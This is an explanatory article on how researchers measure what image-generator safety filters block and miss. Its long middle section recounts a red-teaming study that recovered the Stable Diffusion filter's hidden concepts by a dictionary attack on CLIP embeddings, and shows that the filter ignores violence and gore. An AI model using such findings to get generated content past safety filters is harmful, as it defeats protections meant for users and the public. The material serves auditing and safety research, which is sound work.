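# How researchers work out what an image generator's safety filter blocks and misses

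## What a safety filter consists of and what an outsider can see

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. The companies that run these programs publish rules against certain content, typically sexual pictures, gore, hateful material and deceptive pictures of real people, and enforce the rules with a safety filter. The term here covers every check that stops a request or withholds a picture, whether it acts on the prompt, inside the model or on the finished image. Developers usually describe their filters in outline and don't publish the exact categories, scores and cut-off points, so outsiders have to infer them from what they can see of the service.

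OpenAI runs one of the largest image generators in use in late 2026. Its current version, Images 2.6, works inside ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests, and users make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Google has the image models in its Gemini family and an older line called Imagen. Midjourney and Black Forest Labs' FLUX are also well known. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen widely used generators in March 2026. Eleven were private services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI, and three were models that anyone can download. The available models change quickly. For example, OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, so nobody can now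 repeat a published test of its filter.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks a hosted service for a realistic picture of a man lying injured after a street fight. The service first runs a prompt check, which examines the text before any picture is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two rounds of this check in the version released in September 2026. A language model compares the request with the policy and refuses what it judges to be a violation. If the request passes, a second model examines the text together with any photographs the user has uploaded, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can combine into a forbidden edit.

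Companies differ in how much they tell the user about a block at this point. OpenAI's API returns an error with the code `moderation_blocked`. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the error may also give the stage (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and broad categories such as violence or harassment, but not the internal labels or scores. OpenAI also advises most app builders to show users a generic message and keep the details in their logs, so an app's user will often know less than its developer. Black Forest Labs returns the status "Request Moderated", and its example response contains no category.

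In a chat product, a language model usually stands between the user and the image generator, and it may refuse by writing that it cannot make the picture. Researchers call this a model-level refusal. In a system-level refusal, the surrounding service blocks the request and returns an error code or an empty result. A script that counts refusals by looking only for errors would miss the model-level ones. For its Gemini image models, for example, Google Cloud reports a blocked prompt with a "blocked reason", but a refusal that the model writes itself ends with the code STOP, which is also the code for an ordinary finished answer.

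OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives some idea of what written refusals add. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the filter. With only the blocking of prompts and finished pictures switched on, the system failed on safety in 4.5% of cases and refused requests the policy allows, known as over-blocking, in 5.9%. When the chat model could also refuse, safety failures fell to 2.9% and over-blocking rose to 14.4%, a large increase in over-blocking for a modest gain in safety. The conversations came from people trying to break the system, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

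Some services also change the user's words. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* explains that with DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI generator that Microsoft offered on its Azure cloud, a language model added a safety and quality message to the prompt before content filtering, so the filter checked text that the user had not written. Microsoft adds that customers could not turn the rewriting off and that the same prompt could come out differently each time. OpenAI's newer image tool works similarly. The chat model revises the prompt "for improved performance", and a developer can read the new text in the `revised_prompt` field. If the rewriting turns the injured man into a man sitting on a kerb while a friend helps him up, the user gets a picture and no error, and nothing on the screen shows the change unless the app displays the revised prompt.

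The image model then draws the picture, limited by what it learned in training. Developers clean the training data, and OpenAI writes in the Images 2.5 card that it uses classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content. A model trained on few gory pictures will probably draw gore badly or leave it out, with no sign to an outsider that this stage is the cause.

The image check comes last and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. At this stage, Black Forest Labs returns "Content Moderated" instead of "Request Moderated", and Google's Gemini models return a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY. The filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable generator, replaces a blocked picture with a black one. A service may also blur the picture, which shows the user that the model drew something. If the user asked for several pictures, the only sign of a block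 may be that fewer arrive. Google Cloud tells customers of its video generator Veo to treat a shortfall as a sign that some output was blocked.

The response to a request does not always show whether a filter blocked it. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Empty response from Imagen 3 with status 200*, a user reported that a request involving two presidents meeting had returned a success code but no image. Someone replied that a filter for political figures might be responsible, but this was a guess. Filter codes can also be missing because of the customer's own settings, since Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists reporting them as an option. Some enforcement happens only after a response is delivered. For biological risks, OpenAI reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts, which tests of single prompts would not reveal.

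### Policy, filter and ability

The written policy (what the company says it prohibits), the filter's behaviour (what the checks actually stop) and the model's ability (what it could draw with every check switched off) are separate things. So if the user never gets the picture of the injured man, that doesn't show that the service forbids such pictures.

When a user asks for a picture of an injury and doesn't get one, a check may have blocked it, in which case the service usually returns an error code or a written refusal. The block does not prove that the policy forbids the picture, since the filter may have made a mistake. It is also possible that the service rewrote the prompt to remove the injury, or that the model cannot draw one convincingly. In both cases the user sees a mild picture and no error, and only the revised prompt, if the service returns it, can help to tell them apart.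 Hoag and colleagues deal with this by using "model" to mean the whole deployed system and recording one of three outcomes for each prompt: a refusal, a picture without the content in question, or a picture with it. This is a sound way to count outcomes, but it does not explain why a picture lacks the content.

The middle outcome can be very large. For the Images 2.5 card OpenAI sent its system prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the results automatically. These are the figures for Sunburst, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models:

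| Kind of prompt | Safe picture made | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

Almost the same small share of unsafe pictures reached the user in the sexual and violent rows. An outsider who counted only refusals would miss this and conclude that OpenAI filters sexual content heavily and violence hardly at all. The system mostly produced something harmless from the violent prompts, but the card does not break down how much of that came from rewriting, from training or from prompts that were less dangerous than their writers intended. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels may contain errors.

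The reverse mistake is to credit a weak model with good safety. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a set of 6,802 test scenarios for models that handle both text and pictures, notes that a risk score alone doesn't show whether a model behaved safely or failed to follow the instruction. Its results seem to include an example. In scenarios where the user edits a picture over several turns, the downloadable model OmniGen2 produced harmful results in 17.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 31.3%. The study also gives an average risk rating, which counts a refusal as 0, a harmless result as 1, and a harmful one as 2 or 3. OmniGen2 averaged 1.29 and GPT-5 0.97, which means that GPT-5 refused at least a third of the requests and OmniGen2 no more than about 6%. Most of OmniGen2's harmless results were therefore not refusals, and were probably harmless because it couldn't carry out the edits.

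### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many image checks use a number to decide whether a picture is forbidden. They usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or pictures, arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. The filter stores an embedding for each forbidden concept, computes one for the new picture, and measures how nearly it points in the same direction as each stored embedding. This measure, the cosine similarity, is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A result of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

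Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the concept "gore" be (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. A photograph of a wound has the embedding (0, 4, 3), also of length 5. The products add up to 0 + 12 + 12 = 24, and 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks. With a threshold of 0.80, four invented pictures fare as follows:

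| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "gore" | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a wound | (0, 4, 3) | 0.96 | blocked | yes |
| Cook with tomato sauce on his apron | (3, 2, 6) | 0.86 | blocked | no, false positive |
| Pencil drawing of a stabbing | (2, 1, 2) | 0.73 | shown | no, false negative |
| Garden party | (4, 0, 3) | 0.48 | shown | yes |

The picture of the cook is a false positive, a case of over-blocking. The drawing is a false negative, or miss, because the policy forbids it but the filter lets it through. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would allow the cook but still miss the drawing, while lowering it to 0.70 would catch the drawing but still block the cook. No threshold gets both right, because the harmless picture scores higher than the forbidden one. Fixing this requires a better embedding or a different concept.

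The filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion works on this principle, as the blogger tananhbui89 explains in a walk-through of its code. OpenAI's current check is instead a multimodal model that the company trained to reason about the content policy and the intent of a prompt. It makes the same two kinds of error, but it may have no single setting to adjust.

Precision and recall summarise a filter's errors over many pictures. Precision is the share of blocked pictures that are actually forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden pictures that the filter blocks. If 50 of 1,000 pictures are forbidden and the filter blocks 60, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. If only 5 of the 1,000 were forbidden, the same filter would catch 4 and, at the same error rates, wrongly block about 21 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to 16%. Precision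 measured on a test set full of forbidden material is therefore a poor guide to precision in everyday use, where such requests are presumably much rarer.

Outsiders also cannot judge whether a hosted service's image check was right to block a picture, because the check keeps them from seeing it.

### Filters to download and filters behind a service

When the filter comes with the model, a researcher can do a white-box inspection by reading the code, looking up the thresholds, and running the filter on any number of labelled pictures to compute precision and recall directly. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can change or remove the filter, so the inspection describes the published version, which may differ from what a particular user has. A hosted service allows only a black-box test, in which the researcher controls the inputs and records the outputs. The company can change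 the filter at any time, so Hoag and colleagues call their results a snapshot of March 2026.

People run these tests for different reasons. Application developers mainly worry about over-blocking. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, another thread on Google's forum, a developer complained that the filter had removed every image generated from a request for a close-up of a determined man in a sharp suit. Auditors and regulators care more about misses, because they want to know whether a company follows its own policy. Artists have reason to study both errors, since they may want a generator to refuse requests for their characters or likeness, but it may also refuse their own legitimate work. Hoag and colleagues, from Sony's AI research arm and its parent group, tested how generators handle famous characters, celebrities and logos because, they say, developers and users find it hard to tell how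 the services differ.

Two honest tests of the same service can disagree because the customer sets part of the filter. OpenAI offers a standard filter level and a less restrictive one. It also lets developers use a separate moderation service for text and pictures for free, so an app may add its own checks to the generator's. Black Forest Labs has a tolerance setting from 0, the strictest, to 6, with 2 as the default. A test run at 2 may find a much higher refusal rate (the share of requests for which the filter leaves the user without a usable image) than users of an app set to 6 experience.

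## Reading the filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. Anyone could download the generator, which came with a safety filter consisting of a single image check. The check's code was public but undocumented, and its developers had hidden the list of things it looked for. Five researchers, four of them at ETH Zurich, worked out the list that autumn. A plain-text copy came to light afterwards, so their findings can be compared with the original.

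In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues studied version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion as it came in Diffusers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. They presented the work at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022, a large AI conference.

### The rule

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that produces embeddings for both pictures and texts. OpenAI trained it on pictures with captions, so that the embeddings of a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. A filter can therefore store the embedding of the word "nude" and compare pictures' embeddings with it, so nobody has to collect nude pictures and train a classifier on them.

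Once Stable Diffusion has drawn a picture, CLIP turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored embeddings, which represent forbidden concepts. The developers chose a threshold for each concept by hand, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the software replaces the picture with a black one and prints a warning that suggests trying a different prompt or seed (the random number the generator starts from, which lets one prompt yield many pictures).

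A score of 1 means the same direction, but CLIP's scores for a picture and a text usually stay far below that, even when the text describes the picture well. A threshold of 0.19 is therefore less strict than it sounds. Because the useful range is narrow, differences of a hundredth matter.

Three more embeddings, called "special care" concepts in the code, stand for children. They never block a picture by themselves, so a photograph of a child's birthday party can match one of them and still reach the user. They change how the filter treats everything else. The full rule has three steps:

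1. Compare the picture with the three special-care concepts. If it exceeds the threshold for any of them, set the adjustment to 0.01. Otherwise leave it at 0.
2. For each of the 17 main concepts, compute a score: similarity − threshold + adjustment.
3. If any of the 17 scores is above 0, withhold the picture.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19, and stays well below the other 16 thresholds. Its score is 0.185 − 0.19 + 0 = −0.005, so the filter allows it. If the same picture also matches a special-care concept, its score becomes 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005 and the filter blocks it. Adding 0.01 to the score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.19 to 0.18.

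The study describes this adjustment in two contradictory ways. According to the main text, the thresholds fall when a picture resembles a child. In the appendix's pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, the adjustment is 0 when a special-care concept matches and 0.01 when none does. Taken literally, the pseudocode would make the filter more lenient towards pictures of children. It would block the picture in the example but show it if a child appeared in it.

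The published code agrees with the main text. In Hugging Face's version, the adjustment starts at 0, a special-care match raises it to 0.01, and the program adds it to the score of every main concept. Vicki Boykis quotes the same lines in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, a blog post from around the time of the conference, so they were not a later correction. Bumblebee, a library that reimplements the filter in the programming language Elixir, does the same arithmetic under the comment "Use a lower threshold if an image has any sensitive concept". The appendix therefore contains a slip, though it affects none of the study's findings. A programmer who rebuilt the filter from the appendix would reverse the extra protection for children.

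The function name `cosine_distance` is also misleading. The function computes similarity, so a high value means that the picture is close to the concept. The program rounds each score to three decimal places before comparing it with 0, so a picture has to exceed a threshold by about 0.0005 to count. A second routine in the same file, written for another model format, doesn't round the scores, so the two could disagree about a picture that lands almost exactly on a threshold, though this must be very rare.

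### Recovering the hidden concepts

The researchers had the code and thresholds but still did not know what the 17 embeddings stood for, because the developers had deliberately withheld the words. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed a passage for the generator's documentation that describes the concepts as "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The passage also describes the filter as comparing "class probability", which is loose wording because the code computes cosine similarities, not probabilities.

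Nobody can read the word "nude" from an embedding's 768 numbers, and no simple calculation turns an embedding back into its text. But anyone can turn text into an embedding, because CLIP is free to download, and the same text always produces the same embedding. Rando and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from password cracking called a dictionary attack. Websites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. A thief who steals the hashes can't unscramble them, but can scramble every word in a dictionary and look for a result that matches a stolen hash.

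To run one on the filter, the researchers needed the exact version of CLIP that had produced the stored embeddings. The documentation didn't name it. They found it in proposed changes to the code that had never become part of the official release: it was ViT-L/14, one of the versions that OpenAI had published. They then put together a dictionary from five lists:

- the 10,000 most common English words
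- a list of obscene words
- a second list of offensive and profane words
- names of body parts
- the names of all forums on the website Reddit with more than 50,000 users

They computed an embedding for every entry and compared it with the stored ones. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the concept. When no single word matched a concept, they used the ten closest words to guess phrases. They found "explicit content" this way because "explicit" and "content" each scored high.

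The search took about a minute on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, which most cloud providers rented out for less than a dollar. Finding the right version of CLIP and guessing the phrases presumably took far longer, but the researchers didn't report that time.

The method needed little computation because few words could plausibly be on the list. A filter for unsafe pictures will contain short English terms for unsafe things, and a dictionary of ten or twenty thousand entries holds most of them. By contrast, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible random passwords of 12 letters and digits (62¹², counting uppercase and lowercase letters separately).

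CLIP also gives hints that a proper hash does not. If a guess is wrong by one letter, its hash is completely different and doesn't show how close the guess was. CLIP places similar meanings near one another, so a partly right guess gets a high score. This matters most for phrases. A list of 10,000 words can form about 100 million ordered pairs, but the ten words closest to a given concept can form only 90. Even if the right phrase is not among the 90, the words indicate its subject.

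The researchers matched 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly, along with two of the three special-care concepts. Grouped by kind, with the corrections that came later and only the milder terms spelled out, the list looks like this:

| Kind of concept | Number | Examples | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or adults-only material in general, including one swear word | 8 | "sexual", "nsfw", "18+", "explicit content", "uncensored" | 0.18–0.21 |
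| Nudity | 3 | "nude", "naked" | 0.19–0.22 |
| Parts of the body | 6 | not listed here | 0.19–0.21 |
| Special care: children | 3 | "young girl", "young child" | 0.19–0.22 |

("Nsfw" stands for "not safe for work", internet shorthand for pictures, mostly sexual, that people would not want on their screen in an office.)

After the study came out, someone told the researchers that the concepts were already listed in plain text in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation whose collection of web pictures and captions supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. The list was easy to overlook because the repository's front page, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes a different tool, a small classifier that gives each picture a single score between 0 and 1. Nothing in the repository connected the list with Stable Diffusion, and Stable Diffusion's developers had not mentioned the repository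 when users asked about the hidden concepts.

The list confirmed that the attack had worked and supplied the three concepts the researchers had only approximated. LAION's file has five special-care concepts but the filter uses three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### What a near match can get wrong

The three approximate answers all had high scores:

| Best guess | Similarity to the stored embedding | Actual concept |
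|---|---|---|
| "small girl" | 0.94 | "little girl" |
| a body part | 0.95 | the same body part, with "visible" in front |
| "naked person" | 0.93 | "naked child" |

The first two guesses are harmless mistakes, since they mean nearly the same as the real phrases. The third, "naked person", was the best guess for one of the 17 main concepts that is specifically about children. That concept can block a picture without any special-care match. With "naked person" in its place, the filter would appear to deal with children only through the adjustment of 0.01, on top of concepts that make no distinction of age. For a parent or a regulator, the concept about children may be the most important entry on the list.

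The scores didn't reveal the error, since the misleading guess scored only 0.01 below the harmless "small girl". CLIP's text embeddings reflect overall likeness, so two short phrases that share a word and a general subject tend to score high even when the remaining word changes the meaning. A score of 0.93 is good evidence that the concept involves nudity, but poor evidence of whose nudity it involves.

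An easy safeguard, when a researcher can't find an exact match, is to report every phrase that scores almost as well as the best one. If "naked person" and several phrases about particular groups of people had scored within a few hundredths of one another, readers would have known that the age was uncertain.

An exact match is much less doubtful, because two different phrases are very unlikely to produce the same 768 numbers. The LAION list also supported the matches. But an exact match only identifies the words the developers started from. The filter compares pictures with the numbers for those words, and some pictures near the numbers for "nsfw" have nothing to do with what people mean by the term.

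### What the filter covers

All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity. None covers violence, gore, hate symbols or self-harm. Before Rando and colleagues knew which concepts the filter covered, they had generated violent and other disturbing pictures, including scenes of severe suffering, and the filter had let them through. The filter also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's DALL·E restricted at the time.

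This finding is unusually solid because the list and the pictures agree. The pictures alone would have shown only that the filter failed to block the violent ones the researchers tried, perhaps because the scores fell just short of a threshold. The list shows that the filter has no concept of violence to compare a picture with. It may still occasionally block a violent picture that happens to resemble one of the sexual concepts.

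The developers prohibited gore, but the filter did not block it. Boykis quotes the generator's documentation, which lists "representations of egregious violence and gore" as a misuse of the model, along with impersonating people without their consent and spreading disinformation. The filter enforced only some of the developers' rules, and the rest depended on users following them. Lowering the thresholds would only have made the filter stricter about sex and nudity, so to block gore the developers would have had to add concepts for it.

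Rando and colleagues, and Andreas Stöckl in a separate study, found that the filter also let through some of the sexual images it was meant to block.

### Harmless pictures that the filter blocked

Rando and colleagues did not look for over-blocking systematically, but they found an example. They asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, each with a different seed. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", the filter blocked nothing.

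Eight out of 15 is 53%, but with so few attempts the true rate for that prompt is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method (which suits small samples), runs from 30% to 75%. The study doesn't report the number of attempts for the other names. If the researchers made 15 for each, the same method gives an interval from 0 to about 20%. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the filter treated Trump and, say, Biden alike, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur in only about one in 450 such comparisons.

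The 53% figure comes from one prompt, which the researchers noticed because the filter kept blocking it. The figure cannot be used to estimate how often the filter blocks harmless pictures in general, or even harmless pictures of Trump.

The researchers ran the filter themselves, so they could see which concepts had caused it to block the pictures. They could also check that none of the pictures was explicit. All the pictures they print had exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". CLIP had evidently come to associate Trump's appearance with these terms. The study does not say how, though CLIP learned from captions, and people attach such labels to many things besides nudity. This could happen without anyone intending to restrict pictures of Trump. The associations came with CLIP, and the developers may not have known about them.

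Two of the abstract pictures that the artist Hannu Töyrylä had shared on Twitter matched concepts for nudity and also one of the special-care concepts, although they showed neither a body nor a child. The filter therefore applied its stricter thresholds to both pictures.

Ordinary users could not investigate blocks like this because the program computes a score for every concept but returns only a yes or a no. Boykis got a black square while making an illustration with dolphins and could only guess that the picture was close to one of the sexual terms. Rando and colleagues published an online notebook that names the concepts a picture matches. It would have shown her the cause if she had still had the picture.

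### How often it blocks harmless pictures

Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, provides a much larger count, although he was mainly studying which things the generator could draw, not over-blocking. He took 26,204 nouns for objects from WordNet, a database of English words, used each noun's dictionary definition as a prompt, and generated ten pictures per noun with version 1.4. Of the 262,040 pictures, 4,620 (1.76%) came out black.

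Not all of these were mistakes, because WordNet includes some nouns that could be expected to produce sexual pictures. Stöckl did not separate the correct blocks from the mistaken ones, but he gives "system clock", a computer component, as a clear mistake. The 1.76% is best read as an upper limit on over-blocking for prompts of this kind.

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured false positives by running three filters on photographs known to be harmless. One was the filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they call "CLIP-distance". On one test set of 11,685 photographs without people, it flagged 131, or 1.1%. The other two filters, a conventional image classifier and a classifier trained on CLIP embeddings, flagged 10 and 1 respectively.

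When forbidden pictures are rare, most of the pictures a filter blocks can be harmless, even if it blocks only 1.1% of all harmless pictures. In a hypothetical case where 100 of every 100,000 pictures are sexual and the filter catches 80 of them, it would also block about 1,100 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the blocked pictures would be sexual.

Leu and colleagues also tested photographs of people. All three filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, and most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. The Stable Diffusion filter's bias is hard to trace to any particular choice by its developers. They never trained it on examples, so the bias probably comes from CLIP, from the selection of concepts, or from both. The audit is limited as evidence about this filter because it used photographs, and the filter is meant to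 check generated pictures. The researchers also lacked a suitable set of labelled forbidden pictures, so they did not measure misses. They point out that a filter can get a low false positive rate by letting too much through.

When a harmless prompt returns a blocked image, the generator may be at fault rather than the filter. Two researchers who worked on making Stable Diffusion safer told the conference magazine CVPR Daily in 2023 that the plain prompt "Asian woman" might unexpectedly return a blocked image. If the generator learned from web pictures that sexualised Asian women, it might draw nudity that nobody had asked for, and the filter would be right to block it. The user sees a black square either way. *Attention Shift* (2024), a study of ways to steer image models away from unsafe content, also lists a few safe prompts that returned black images. These examples show that harmless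 prompts can fail, but to tell whether the filter was wrong, researchers have to see the blocked pictures, as Rando and colleagues did.

### Later measurements of what it misses

Three later studies compared the filter's decisions with human labels. The filter looked fairly good in one and poor in the other two, but much of that difference comes from what each study counted as unsafe.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 pictures and labelled them by hand using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy. Before testing a filter, they checked which categories it was built to detect. They scored the Stable Diffusion filter on the sexual category only. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

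F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The filter's F1 was 0.785 overall, 0.833 on real pictures and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, so it did worse on the kind of picture it was made to check. Several filters showed a similar drop, which Qu and colleagues attribute to differences in style and layout between generated pictures and photographs on the web. That explanation fits best for filters trained on photographs. The Stable Diffusion filter had no training of its own, but it relies on CLIP, which may have seen few generated pictures in its training.

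An F1 score does not show which way a filter errs. A filter with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.61 scores 0.727, and so does one with the two values swapped. The first would miss nearly four in ten sexual pictures and rarely block a harmless one. The second would catch nine in ten, but nearly four in ten of its blocks would be wrong. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to use the filter in a children's app or in an app for art students.

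*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open project, invited people to look for failures of image generators and counted all kinds of harm. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. The paper notes that the filter mainly detects sexually explicit content and will probably miss violence and harmful stereotypes. The misses therefore include both sexual pictures that the filter failed to recognise and pictures it was not built to detect. The 40% figure is a fair measure of how well the filter covers unsafe content in general, but not of how well it detects sexual content.

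The most recent comparison is in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), which tested three filters to find one that could automatically label pictures from newer image generators. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with these labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. The researchers chose the Moderation API for their study.

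Agreement of 59% is not much better than a coin toss if the sample was about half safe and half unsafe. If more of the images were safe, a filter that never blocked anything could reach 59%. The figure does not separate misses from false positives. Misses are the more likely explanation for the disagreement, given how much unsafe content falls outside the 17 concepts, but the agreement rate alone can't establish this.

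These results fit the concept list. The filter detects sexual pictures moderately well and most other forbidden content only by accident. Some researchers would not have needed to test it on violence had they known this, but knowledge of the list spread slowly. Leu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the details of the 17 concepts "have not been revealed", more than a year after Rando and colleagues had published them. In June 2026 the filter's official page, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, still read "More information needed" under training data, testing data and results. Rando and colleagues had asked for open documentation, while the developers had told them that hiding the words kept users from seeing explicit terms.

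### Where the filter is still in use

The filter is old by the standards of the field but still in use, partly because it is free and easy to attach to other software. It examines only the finished picture, regardless of which model generated it. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users discussed adding it to a later version of Stable Diffusion and to customised models, and one user replied that it probably wasn't tied to any particular version. The code isn't, but the filter's error rates will differ between generators because they produce different pictures.

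In October 2025 the original download, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* on Hugging Face, still included the filter in two sizes, 1.22 gigabytes and 608 megabytes. The hosting company DeepInfra was offering the same generator in early 2026. On its page, *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, it repeated the statement that the concepts are intentionally hidden, although the full list had been public for more than three years.

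Researchers also use the filter to check whether pictures are safe. *OpenSDI* (2025), a dataset for training programs to recognise AI-generated pictures, used it as one of several detectors to verify that 100% of its pictures were safe for work. The filter can support that claim only for sexual content, and the rest of the claim depends on the other detectors and the choice of source pictures. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a filter for prompts, gives one reason for the older filter's popularity by calling it the only open-source option meant for image generators of this type. That was an overstatement by December 2024, since Qu and colleagues had already released an open tool for checking both real and generated pictures.

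Some of the copies in use differ from the filter that Rando and colleagues studied. On Replicate, a service that runs AI models for other people's software, littletry's *nsfw-filter-custom* is an unofficial version built on the filter from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It had about 1,300 runs by August 2026. Customers can adjust the thresholds to make the ordinary detection less strict, but the stricter treatment of pictures that match the special-care concepts stays the same. Such a copy uses the same 17 concepts, so it still misses violence. Its error rates depend on where the customer sets the thresholds, so the original filter's rates don't apply to it.

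## What can be inferred when only the outputs are visible

Researchers can't inspect a hosted service's filter directly, as they can Stable Diffusion's, so they usually summarise its behaviour with a refusal rate. The same filter can produce very different rates depending on how researchers choose, repeat and count the requests. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they are attributed to a named study.

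### One total, several stages

Suppose a service has a prompt check that refuses 30% of requests and an image check that blocks 20% of the pictures it examines, and the two work independently. Of 100 requests, 70 pass the prompt check. The image check then blocks 14 of those 70, so 56 requests produce a picture and the refusal rate is 44%. For two independent checks with rates a and b, the combined rate is

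1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

If a service refuses 44% of requests, researchers can't tell from that total how many checks it runs or how strict each one is, because a single check or several together could produce it.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because they look for much the same content. The total is 30% if the image check would stop only requests that the prompt check has already refused, and 50% if the two never overlap.

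Some services report which stage blocked a request. OpenAI's error message may include the stage, but "input" covers both the prompt and any uploaded pictures, so it doesn't show which of the two rounds of OpenAI's prompt check blocked the request. Google Cloud publishes support codes for its image models, with different codes for a violent prompt and a violent picture. One code, for realistic pictures of celebrities or children, applies to both stages.

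The wording of an error can also help show whether the filter blocked the prompt or the finished picture. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models*, the service returns the code `contentFilter` in both cases, and only the accompanying message distinguishes them, by mentioning a generated image when the picture was rejected. A script that saves only the codes would lose this distinction. Hoag and colleagues could not tell these two stages apart because the filtering code they relied on covered both.

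For *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Riccio, Curto and Oliver sent 161 prompts to five generators and sorted the interventions they saw into six kinds. Two kinds indicate whether the prompt or the picture triggered the intervention. Two more, blurred pictures and fewer than four pictures, suggest an image check. Of the remaining two, a black screen may be a blocked picture, as with Stable Diffusion, but it could also come from an earlier stage, and a request for a more specific prompt may have nothing to do with safety. In this study, the last four kinds appeared only in Microsoft's Image Creator, so these signs may not be available elsewhere.

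A written refusal may still be a system-level refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of chatbots, separates fixed replies from replies that the model composes, and attributes the fixed ones to a moderation rule and the composed ones to the model's training. A researcher can find fixed replies by looking for identical sentences in answer to clearly different prompts. The link between the type of reply and its mechanism is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

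Timing and repetition give weaker hints. A very quick refusal suggests that the service never started drawing, but on a busy server even an early refusal can be slow. If the same prompt sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, the image check may be reacting to different pictures, a language model may be judging the prompt differently each time, or the service may be rewriting it differently. Seeing the rewritten prompt would help narrow this down, but services don't always return it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI's service began returning an empty field instead around March 2026.

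Even perfect stage labels don't show how the image check would have handled requests that were blocked at the prompt. In the example above, the labels would show 30 blocks at the prompt and 14 at the image. The image check's block rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%, because it never examined the other 30 requests. Those 30 were probably the most extreme, so the image check might have blocked most of them. A low block rate at the second stage can therefore result from a strict first stage.

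### What zero refusals can rule out

A single refusal shows that a filter sometimes blocks that kind of request, though perhaps for a reason the researcher didn't have in mind. Seeing no refusals is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how many requests the researcher made.

Let p be the true refusal rate for some kind of request. The service accepts one request with probability 1 − p, and it accepts n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest refusal rate that is still reasonably compatible with no refusals, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

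(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 15 requests, 0.05^(1/15) is 0.819, so the bound is about 18%. If the service refused 18% of such requests, a researcher would still see no refusals in about one of every 20 tests of 15 requests. (The earlier figure of about 20% came from Wilson's two-sided interval.) For larger samples, 3/n approximates the bound well.

| Requests, none refused | One-sided 95% upper bound |
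|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

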